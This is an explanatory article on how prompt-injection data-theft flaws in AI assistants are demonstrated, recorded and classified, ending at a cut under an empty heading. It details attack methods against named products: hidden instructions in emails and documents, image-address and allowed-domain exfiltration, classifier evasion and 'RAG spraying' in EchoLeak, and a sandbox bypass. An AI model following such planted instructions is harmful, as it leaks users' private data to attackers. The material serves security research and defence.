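# How data-theft flaws in AI applications are tracked, and how they reach the OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST frameworks

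## How AI applications leak data, and who keeps the records

An AI application passes its users' requests to a large language model, usually with other data, and then displays or acts on what the model returns. Examples include ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a company's email and documents. Engineers call an application an agent if it can also take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. Since 2023, security researchers have shown in many products that an outsider can plant text where the application will read it, and that the application may then send its user's private data to that outsider. Moving data out in this way is called data exfiltration.

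Three organisations turn such findings into advice through public frameworks. OWASP, a nonprofit, publishes a ranked list of risks called the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, keeps a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS. NIST, the US standards institute, writes guidance. There are also two older reference systems: CVE, which gives individual software flaws a number, and CWE, which lists the types of weakness behind them.

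### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. When someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the application builds that sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that models are useful because they follow instructions, and that they do so whether the instructions come from the user or from someone else's web page.

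In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open in the browser. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors steered the chatbot. The researchers also foresaw attacks on assistants that read email, hold personal data and send replies, with no human involved at any step.

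The broader term, prompt injection, dates from 2022. The firm Preamble reported the behaviour to OpenAI that May, according to Johann Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024), and Willison later named it. Willison complains that many developers now take the term to mean jailbreaking, where a user talks a chatbot into saying something its maker forbids, and so dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model maker. An indirect injection harms the user through the developer's own product.

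The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says he thinks the comparison is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the hidden one as tokens to continue from. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

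Developers try to distinguish outside text from instructions by wrapping it in tags, labeling it as untrusted, or warning the model to ignore any instructions inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The labels enter the same context as everything else, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. Blocking known attack phrases is less effective because an attacker can always find another wording.

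Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, went further and proved a limit. An ordinary model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the same conversion for everything, so the word "write" yields the same vector in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. Now imagine the best possible detector, which examines one of the model's internal representations and must decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. Its error rate is

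½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' representations lie as distributions: 0 if the distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even this ideal detector gets one case in twenty wrong. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. The rest of the proof adds that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides whether to call a tool, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour across endless ways of encoding the same content.

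The theorem is a little weaker than it first looks. Raw word vectors for instructions and emails overlap because the two share a vocabulary, but Pant and colleagues only assume that the overlap continues deeper in the network, where each representation also reflects the surrounding words. The property they show cannot be guaranteed is also an odd fit for data theft. It requires a model's decisions to stay the same when an attacker re-encodes the same content, so a model that followed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. The proof rules out one kind of guarantee and gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

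The theorem does not cover designs that enforce the separation between instructions and data by construction, for example by letting a separate program outside the model decide which tool calls go ahead. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a way to build the separation into the model itself, by rotating the vectors of data tokens so that they differ from those of instructions from the first layer on. Models built this way separated the two better in tests, but the design does not guarantee separation. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real authority that an outsider can steer, and using ordinary software to limit what it can do.

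### The three conditions for theft

A steerable model is not enough for theft. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names three conditions that an application must combine before an attacker can steal data through it:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker can influence;
- a way to send data out.

Suppose Ruth runs a small accountancy firm and has connected an assistant to her mailbox, where it can search old messages, summarise new ones and send replies. A stranger emails her to ask about fees and includes, in white type on a white background, instructions for the assistant to find clients' bank details in the archive and forward them to the stranger. When Ruth asks for a summary of her unread mail, the application adds the stranger's email to the model's input. The model returns a request to search the archive, then a request to send a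 message, and the application carries out both without Ruth clicking on anything. She still gets her summary.

Suppose first that the assistant can open new enquiries one at a time and a folder of published fee tables, but not the archive. The hidden paragraph still reaches the model, and the model may follow it, but the assistant can only forward information that the stranger could have found on the firm's website.

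Or suppose Ruth keeps the archive connected but has the mail server pass on only messages that her own staff wrote. The stranger's paragraph never reaches the model, so the attack does not begin. In practice, though, text from outsiders is hard to keep out. If a colleague forwards the stranger's enquiry with "can you deal with this?", the paragraph reaches the model after all.

The last option is to remove the assistant's means of sending data out. If the assistant cannot send mail, and the application strips images and links from its answers, the model may well collect the bank details, but they won't get past Ruth's screen. Willison, in a note collected among his *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, considers this usually the easiest of the three to remove, and most vendors' fixes have worked this way. But the channels through which data can leave are easy to overlook. Rehberger lists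 several besides email. An application may load an image automatically, and if the image's address contains the stolen text, the attacker's server receives that text as part of the request. Chat programs that fetch a preview of every link leak in the same way. A clickable link can also leak data, but the user has to click it. Even a list of approved web domains can fail if one of them lets anyone store data there.

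Removing a condition blocks the theft but leaves the injection in place. Even if the assistant had no way to send data out, the stranger's paragraph could still make it give Ruth a false summary, a danger that Greshake and colleagues list separately from data theft. The attack does not work every time, because a model may respond differently to the same input, but the stranger can send another email. Willison regards a filter that stops 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security.

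All three conditions are also features Ruth wanted. David C describes a rule of thumb that preserves more of them, which came from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. The assistant could then search the archive when Ruth asks it to, but not while a stranger's email is in its input.

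### Flaw, weakness, technique, incident, risk

News reports tend to call everything in Ruth's story a vulnerability. The record-keepers divide it into separate things.

| Term | What it describes | In Ruth's case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a product | A fault in particular versions of one product | Her assistant forwards mail on a stranger's instructions | CVE |
| Type of weakness | A condition behind similar flaws in many products | The developer mixes outside text into the prompt and relies on the model to sort it out | CWE |
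| Attack technique | A method that works against more than one product | Hiding instructions in an email | MITRE ATLAS |
| Incident | An event in which a real attacker acted or real harm occurred | The stranger receives the bank details | Incident databases; some ATLAS case studies |
| Risk category | A heading under which organisations group dangers and set priorities | Prompt injection | OWASP Top 10 |

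A real record shows how easily these run together. CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, concerns GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss it in entries called issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The copy of the record in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) lists the affected versions, which makes it a flaw in one product. It also carries the label CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection. And CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, marked its exploitation as "none". The record is good evidence that the flaw existed, and it reports no incident at all. (It cannot show that nobody ever used the flaw, only that CISA had no sign of it when it made the assessment.)

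CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance in one product. GitLab's repair therefore fixed one vulnerability, but the weakness remains wherever else developers build prompts the same way. Even specialists cannot always tell which weakness caused a flaw. In the notes on CWE-1427, the CWE editors caution that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, misplaced trust in a third-party source, so the obvious label for Ruth's assistant could be wrong.

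The term "incident" causes the most trouble, because not everyone reserves it for attacks with a real victim. If the stranger had been a researcher working with a test mailbox, the same events would have been a demonstration, which proves that the attack works but has no victim. When MITRE announced an expansion of ATLAS to cover more attacks on language models, it wrote of "incidents" that users or security researchers had discovered, which includes demonstrations. A count that includes them is a poor measure of how often criminals steal data this way.

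A risk category is even less like a count of events. Prompt injection again ranked first in OWASP's August 2026 list, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. Practitioners can have good reasons to fear attacks that have rarely happened so far, but the ranking is evidence of their concern and doesn't measure how common the attacks are.

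### Who keeps the records

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, began in December 2001 and became a US nonprofit foundation in 2004. It has more than 250 local chapters, and its contributors produce free documents and tools for people who write software. Its best-known products are ranked lists of ten risks. The latest list for language-model applications (OWASP, 2026) is written for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. It explains each risk with attack scenarios and countermeasures. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving an application more permissions or autonomy than it needs), according to SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with the OWASP project. Ruth's case would fit under any of the three. The list is voluntary, but companies often use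 such lists to decide what to test first.

MITRE is an American nonprofit that operates research centres for the US government. It maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which it calls a "living knowledge base", built from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security groups. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, ATLAS numbers its techniques, groups them by the attacker's goal, and includes case studies that break an attack into steps, but it does not rank them. Defenders use it to plan tests and to describe attacks in shared terms. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases. They say a project with Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and other firms helped to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques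 and more than 20 case studies. Users can also filter the techniques by maturity, which helps to tell emerging threats from established ones.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets measurement standards and writes technical guidance, but does not police companies. Its AI publications include a general framework for managing risk and a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. Private firms can choose whether to adopt them. Government agencies, contractors and corporate risk departments use them, partly because a common vocabulary makes it easier to compare organisations' precautions. OWASP's 2026 list maps its categories to NIST's. NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public record of individual software flaws.

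Those records come from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which started in 1999. MITRE maintains it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and CISA sponsor it. According to NVD, someone who finds a flaw asks MITRE or another authorised body, often a software vendor, for a number, and that body decides whether the flaw qualifies. A flaw with a number is not necessarily fixed, and the vendor can dispute the record. MITRE also maintains CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a list of weakness types. Version 5.0 came out in October 2026, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). NVD staff add a CWE type, and a severity score if one is missing, to the records of flaws they prioritise, such as those that CISA knows attackers are exploiting.

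The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. It reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". For example, if two firms ran the same flawed assistant, the published base score would be the same for both, even if one had its clients' bank details in the mailbox and the other had only fee tables.

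## Published demonstrations of data theft from AI products

Researchers find most data-theft flaws in AI applications. They usually carry out the theft on a test account and then publish a description. A typical write-up explains where the researcher planted the malicious text, shows the assistant's answer, and ends with the attacker's server log or inbox containing the private data. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, for instance, includes a screenshot of an attacker's Google Form holding the contents of a user's mail.

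PromptArmor monitors the AI features in its customers' software, and many other researchers who publish demonstrations also work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of words like "first" and "critical" in their reports. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because in most of the cases below the product's maker later fixed the flaw.

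The cases differ most in the exfiltration channel, the route by which the data leaves.

| Exfiltration channel | How the data leaves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically loaded image | The model writes private text into an image's address, and the user's browser requests the image | ChatGPT with a browsing plugin; Google Bard |
| Permitted domain | The data goes to a site on the maker's approved list, where an attacker can collect it | Superhuman; Claude Cowork |
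| Agent tool | The agent emails the data, posts it in public or visits an address that contains it | Copilot Studio; GitHub's connector |
| Link preview | A messaging program fetches a link that contains the data | Agents in messaging apps |
| Sandbox escape | Code or a web page gets around the limits on its network access | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode; Copilot's code interpreter |

One attack can use several of these. In the Superhuman case, the request came from an image and went to a permitted domain. The label "zero-click" refers instead to how little the victim has to do. The victim never clicks a link or opens the attacker's message, but usually still has to ask the assistant an ordinary question before the model will read the planted text.

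### Images that load by themselves

Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images. If an answer contains an image, even a single grey pixel, the user's browser requests it from the address the model wrote, and the request sends any private text in that address to the server there.

Johann Rehberger demonstrated data theft from ChatGPT in 2023. A user who had switched on a plugin that let ChatGPT read web pages asked for a summary of a page that Rehberger controlled. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT add the earlier conversation to an image address. When the browser tried to display the image, it sent the conversation to Rehberger's server, with no further action from the user. OpenAI started checking image addresses in December 2023, months after Rehberger reported the problem.

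Google's Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, had a defence against data theft through image addresses. Its web page used a Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other material, so the browser would have blocked requests to Rehberger's own server. But the list included Google domains where anyone can run small programs through a service called Apps Script. Rehberger wrote one that copied whatever it received into a document he could read. He then shared a second document, containing instructions for Bard, with the victim. When the victim asked Bard about that document, Bard put their conversation into an image address that pointed to Rehberger's program. Google fixed the flaw in October 2023, about a month after he reported it.

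The browser had applied Google's list correctly. The mistake was to assume that only Google could receive data at a domain it owned.

Image leaks continued to appear in newer products. In May 2025 Willison described one that Omer Mayraz had found in GitLab Duo, the assistant on GitLab's code platform. Mayraz hid instructions in the source code of a public project. If a programmer asked Duo to analyse that project, Duo would open a private merge request (a proposed change to the code), encode its contents and put them in an image address. GitLab fixed the flaw by restricting the links and images in Duo's answers to trusted domains.

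Fixing a flaw in a company's website does not necessarily fix it in the company's phone app. In late 2024, Rehberger found an image leak in Claude's iOS app, which Anthropic fixed, and said that mobile apps often have this problem too. Other companies have declined to treat such leaks as flaws. Also in late 2024, Rehberger wrote that xAI had closed all his reports about its chatbot Grok as "Informational". In November 2025, Google told another researcher that an image leak in Antigravity, its new programming tool, was intended behaviour.

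### Domains on the approved list

Superhuman is an email program with a built-in assistant. In December 2025 PromptArmor sent a test user an email containing instructions in white text on a white background. Visible text would also have worked, because the user never had to open the email. When the user asked for a summary of the past hour's mail, the assistant retrieved that email along with the others. The planted text claimed that users must have a chance to give feedback on their search results, and it included a link to a feedback form.

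Superhuman's Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown domains but allowed docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. A form's creator can make links with the answers already filled in, and requesting such a link can submit the form. The assistant filled in the answer with the text of the user's emails and presented the link as an image. When the browser requested the image, it submitted the form to the attacker. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in a single answer, and parts of more than 40 in another.

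The same company's products could leak data in other ways. Superhuman's assistant could open any web address to answer questions about current events, so a planted instruction could make it visit an attacker's site with the data in the address. Superhuman Go, which works alongside the browser, had no effective restriction on images. When a user with a connected Gmail account asked it about a page of customer reviews, an instruction in one of the reviews made it leak financial figures from an email. Grammarly's document assistant had a similar flaw, but it seemed to read only the open document and the user's questions, so private data and planted text would seldom appear there together.

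PromptArmor reported the first flaws on a Friday night. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released its first proper fix on Tuesday. Further findings and fixes followed until 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published its findings.

In September 2025, Noma Security demonstrated a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents for sales and support. An attacker could plant instructions through the public web form that Salesforce customers use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the attacker's enquiry, it put other prospects' email addresses into the URL of an image. Willison explains that the image came from a domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list after its registration had expired, and the researchers had registered it themselves. Salesforce corrected the list and added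 a second check on the URLs its agents can write.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uploaded a user's file to an attacker's account. It was published in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can contact only a few domains. One of them is Anthropic's own programming interface, through which developers upload files to their accounts. In the test, the user connected a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploaded a Word document presented as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for the agent. The document also contained instructions, in one-point white type, for Cowork to upload the largest file it could find using the attacker's access key. Anthropic's server accepted the upload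 as an ordinary one and placed a loan estimate, which included partial social security numbers, in the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's code environment before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness but not fixed it when the article came out. Anthropic had warned users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison objected that this was unfair to ask of non-programmers. The one-point type supports his objection, because a user who opened the document would have seen nothing unusual.

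A list of allowed domains does not show what an attacker could do with them. The default list for Antigravity's browser included webhook.site, a service that records incoming requests. OpenAI gave its programming agent Codex internet access in June 2025. This access was off by default, but the standard list for people who turned it on had 71 domains. OpenAI also suggested allowing only requests that fetch information, not those that submit it. That would stop the kind of upload used against Cowork but would not have stopped the Superhuman attack, because Google Forms accepted data through a request that fetches information.

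Anthropic tried approving individual addresses instead. Claude's web-reading tool could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that came from a search, or that appeared as links on pages it had already read. An instruction to add the user's secrets to a link would fail because the resulting address would not be approved. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had got around this with a website that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site contained instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. Claude was allowed to visit each address, but the order of the visits spelled out the data. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, all of which Claude had stored from earlier conversations. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links it finds on the pages it reads.

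### Tools that send

An agent with an email tool can leak data without a disguised image. Zenity, another security firm, showed this in 2025 with a customer-service agent that it built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for making agents. Zenity modelled it on one that the consultancy McKinsey uses. The agent watched a mailbox, looked up each sender's history and emailed the enquiry to a suitable consultant.

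Zenity's researchers first emailed the agent to find out which data sources and tools it had, then sent it instructions to retrieve the customer records and email them out. No employee had to ask a question or read a message, because each new email started the agent automatically. Microsoft blocked the prompts Zenity had used, but other wordings might still work.

An attacker can also steal data by getting an AI agent to publish it. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated such an attack on the connector through which AI agents use GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They posted a message in a public project asking for more publicity for the project's author. When the author told an agent to look at the project's messages, the agent also read the author's private projects and listed their names in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read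 them. Willison wrote that he didn't know what the best fix would be, since GitHub's connector supplied all three conditions for theft by itself.

Confirmation screens can help, but only for actions the developer thought to cover. OpenAI's browser agent Operator normally asked the user before submitting a form. In February 2025 Rehberger led it to a page with a text box that sent each character to the server as it was typed. Operator copied the user's private email address from another site where the user was logged in and entered it in the box. The address reached the server without a form submission for the user to approve.

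Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product from Anthropic's, had a similar gap in May 2026. The agent could email its own user without approval, and those emails could contain external images. When the user opened such an email, the image addresses could send download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, to an attacker. The links worked without a password. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a later attack that used a malicious skill to fetch new commands from the attacker's server, so the attacker could decide what to steal after the user had installed the skill. The agent could send back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

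Some makers leave it to users to prevent these attacks. In August 2025 Zenity described an attack on Cursor, a programming tool, that began with an email to a company's support desk. The desk's software turned the email into a ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to look at it, Cursor sometimes searched the code for a login token and sent the token to an outside website. Cursor's maker called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Few companies could follow that advice with a support desk, which exists to receive messages from strangers.

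### Link previews in messaging apps

In a web chat, a user has to click a link that contains stolen text before the text is sent to the attacker. Many messaging programs send it without a click because they automatically fetch the linked page to show its title and a picture.

PromptArmor's February 2026 demonstration, *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, applied this to AI agents. Suppose Ruth talked to her assistant through a messaging program, and the stranger's email told the assistant to include a link whose address contained a client's bank details. The details would reach the stranger as soon as the assistant's reply appeared in the conversation, before Ruth could notice the odd link.

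The leak is awkward to fix because the agent's developer controls what the agent writes, while the messaging company controls whether its program fetches the link. Either company could prevent the leak by turning off previews for the agent's messages, if the messaging program offers that setting. A developer who tested the agent only on a web page would not have seen the leak.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

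The best-known zero-click case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. Aim Labs was the research department of Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought that September. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the researchers got past a series of defences with one email.

Only a company's employees can use its Copilot, but anyone can email them. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mail, files and Teams conversations for relevant passages and gives these to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

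The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the message passed. Ravia points out that such a message is inherently hard to detect because ordinary business email is full of instructions to its reader.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind often use an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, then pick the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. A short email has only one vector, and few questions come close to it. The researchers considered altering random characters in copies of the same text. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, this lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same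 direction. A language model could presumably still read the altered text. But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they tried something simpler. They wrote one long email with headings on subjects employees often ask about, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each. They expected the system to split the email into pieces, so that a question on any of these subjects might retrieve one. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

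After reading the instructions, Copilot looked for the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address. Microsoft's filter normally removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise a less common Markdown style in which the address is written separately from the link text. An attack using such a link still required the user to click it. Images written in the same style also passed the filter, and the browser would load them without a click.

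The last obstacle was the Content Security Policy, which allowed images only from an approved list of domains, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers first found a SharePoint page that forwarded requests to an outside server, but only if the victim had already accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams address that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which sent the stolen text to the attacker's server.

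An attacker could obtain anything in the model's context: the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and organisation. The victim only had to ask Copilot about one of the chosen subjects. The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot left it out of the sources it listed. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let a company protect itself. Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January 2025, according to Willison, and Microsoft's fix was rolling out by 11 June.

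Ravia and Willison disagree about how new this was. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which text from outside an organisation makes the model use data from inside it. He argues that precise names lead to precise defences, as with buffer overflows, an old class of memory errors, where programmers developed a specific protection against "stack overflows" once they had distinguished them from the rest. Willison answers that the pattern had already appeared in a dozen products and needs no new name, because the cause has always been that the model can't take account of where its text came from.

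Willison is right about the underlying weakness, but Ravia has a better case about how the attack reached its victim. In the ChatGPT plugin attack, the user had to direct the assistant to the attacker's page, whereas the EchoLeak email could sit unread in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click exploit of this kind in a production system. The product was real, and the attacker needed no account with the company, but Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

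### New exits in 2026

Microsoft's repair closed the Teams route, but researchers found others. In June 2026 Varonis, a data-security firm, disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how it worked. The victim clicked a genuine microsoft.com link containing the planted instructions. A timing fault in the filter that cleans up Copilot's answers let harmful content through, and Microsoft's Bing search engine passed the data to the attacker. The attack could steal emails, calendar entries and files.

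In August Varonis disclosed another attack on Copilot, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries planted in the assistant's long-term memory. Microsoft fixed the flaw, tracked as CVE-2026-24301, on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

Then, on 3 December 2026, the former Aim Labs team published three more zero-click attacks, in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). All three started with an email that the victim did not have to open. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the routes and the dates of the repairs:

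- Copilot wrote confidential text into an image address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server. Microsoft repaired this on 15 November.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's own background software later followed the link. Microsoft repaired this on 11 November.
- Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small Python programs, sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft repaired this on 17 September and rated it critical.

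Bing's domains were already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia printed in the EchoLeak report a year and a half earlier. Data left through Teams in 2025, and it could also leave through Bing in both SearchLeak and ReLeak. The code interpreter should have been safer than either, because Microsoft's documentation described its sandbox (a closed environment for running code) as cut off from outside networks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that this block failed.

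Simonovich's team reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so the image route stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft took between four and seven weeks to fix the interpreter flaw.

In June 2026 OpenAI tried to address all the routes by which data could leave ChatGPT at once. It introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests to reduce data theft through prompt injection. OpenAI assumed that some injections would succeed and focused on keeping the data from leaving. The security firm Check Point found a way to get data out through a different feature, the preview that ChatGPT shows when an answer contains the code of a web page.

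According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT ran the preview in a sandbox and intercepted attempts to open new windows, but only those made by the preview itself. A second frame inside the preview could still use the browser's original function for opening windows, and the sandbox's settings let those windows escape its restrictions. An attacker could deliver a page that exploited this through a crafted prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared conversation, and steal the user's chat messages. In the desktop app, the victim didn't have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

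Lockdown Mode was still a sensible idea, but a limit on outgoing requests has to cover every feature that can reach the network, including those whose developers weren't thinking about prompt injection. The flaw Check Point found was an ordinary browser security mistake, and it would have remained even if the model had resisted every injection.

The demonstrations against Bard, Superhuman, Claude's web reader and Copilot follow the same pattern. The maker blocks the obvious way to send data out, and a researcher finds another through something the maker trusts, sometimes the maker's own server. PromptArmor has published similar demonstrations against Slack AI and Notion AI, and its *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes one against Atlassian's assistant Rovo. Each fix still has some value, because it removes a route that attackers could have copied from the published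 report.

### What a successful demonstration proves

A successful demonstration proves that a particular product, on a particular date, had a path from the attacker's text to the user's data and out again. If Ruth's supplier had told her that its assistant could not send mail to strangers, a single message forwarded to a stranger would disprove that claim.

The date matters because companies can fix online products without their users doing anything. PromptArmor's title states in the present tense that Superhuman's AI "exfiltrates emails", but Superhuman had deployed its last fix the day before publication. A reader who finds the article a year later learns little about whether the product is safe now. Outsiders normally can't repeat the test either, because the old version no longer runs anywhere.

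A demonstration doesn't give the attack's success rate. A firm that tried fifty emails and succeeded once could publish the same screenshots as a firm that succeeded fifty times. Ravia reports that RAG spraying got Copilot to retrieve the email on various topics, but gives no count of the failures. PromptArmor carried out its main Cowork attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and a different attack on Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor describes as more resistant. That shows that an attacker could steer both models, but not how much harder Opus was. The difference may not matter much to a determined attacker. If an email worked only 2% of the time and each attempt were independent, fifty emails would still have about a 64% chance of at least one success. But a company choosing between two assistants would want to know the rate, and also which products researchers attacked without success,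 though those attempts are rarely published.

A demonstration also does not show that anyone used the flaw to steal data. The headline of TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The "hackers" were Simonovich's team, who reported the flaws to Microsoft and know of no attacks on real users. Their statement is limited evidence that none occurred, because researchers outside Microsoft cannot search its customers' records for signs of theft. Microsoft is better able to look, so its assurance about EchoLeak counts for more, although the company also has the most to lose from reporting a theft.

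## How security firms and researchers catalogue these flaws

A large company may use hundreds of products with AI features, but each demonstration covers only one. To find out which products could leak data, the company's security team would have to read the blogs of many research firms, and would probably find nothing about most of its suppliers. Several firms and researchers have built catalogues that partly fill this gap. An entry may describe a product, an attack or a whole supplier, and some catalogues show outsiders much more of their evidence than others.

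PromptArmor, the firm behind the Superhuman and Claude Cowork demonstrations, publishes one catalogue and sells another. Shankar Krishnan and Vikram Jayanthi founded it in 2023, according to Y Combinator's *PromptArmor*, and Y Combinator, a startup investor, accepted it into its Winter 2024 programme. The company started by breaking LLM applications, according to its hiring pitch, which the job board Zero G Talent reproduces. It now sells information about the AI its customers' suppliers use.

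### PromptArmor's public articles

PromptArmor publishes accounts of its attacks in its *Blog*. In May 2026 the index listed 14 of them under "Threat Intelligence". Nine of the titles concern data theft from products such as Slack AI, Notion AI and Hugging Face's chatbot. The other five concern malware, a hijacked programming agent and an attack that takes over the user's screen.

PromptArmor's August 2026 article on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, shows what an entry contains. It explains what the product does, then describes the attack in five steps, with screenshots. A user uploads a file that contains hidden instructions, and Rovo adds the text of private project tickets and documents to a web address and opens it. The attack worked even if an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening web addresses.

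According to the article, PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian sent its thanks and a case number two days later, but did not answer further messages in June and July. PromptArmor published the article on 5 August, with the flaw still open, and ended it with an advertisement for its monitoring service.

The article gives a security team enough detail to understand the attack and look for the same fault in similar products. It doesn't give a success rate or severity score, and without a CVE number the team cannot easily find the same flaw in other records.

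The index is also a poor history of the flaws. An April 2026 copy of PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* listed only nine articles, although PromptArmor had published the Superhuman and Claude Cowork attacks in January. The Notion article was titled "Unpatched Data Exfiltration" in that copy. By May, PromptArmor had dropped "Unpatched" from the title, presumably because Notion had fixed the flaw, but the index gave no date or explanation.

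### The reports that customers buy

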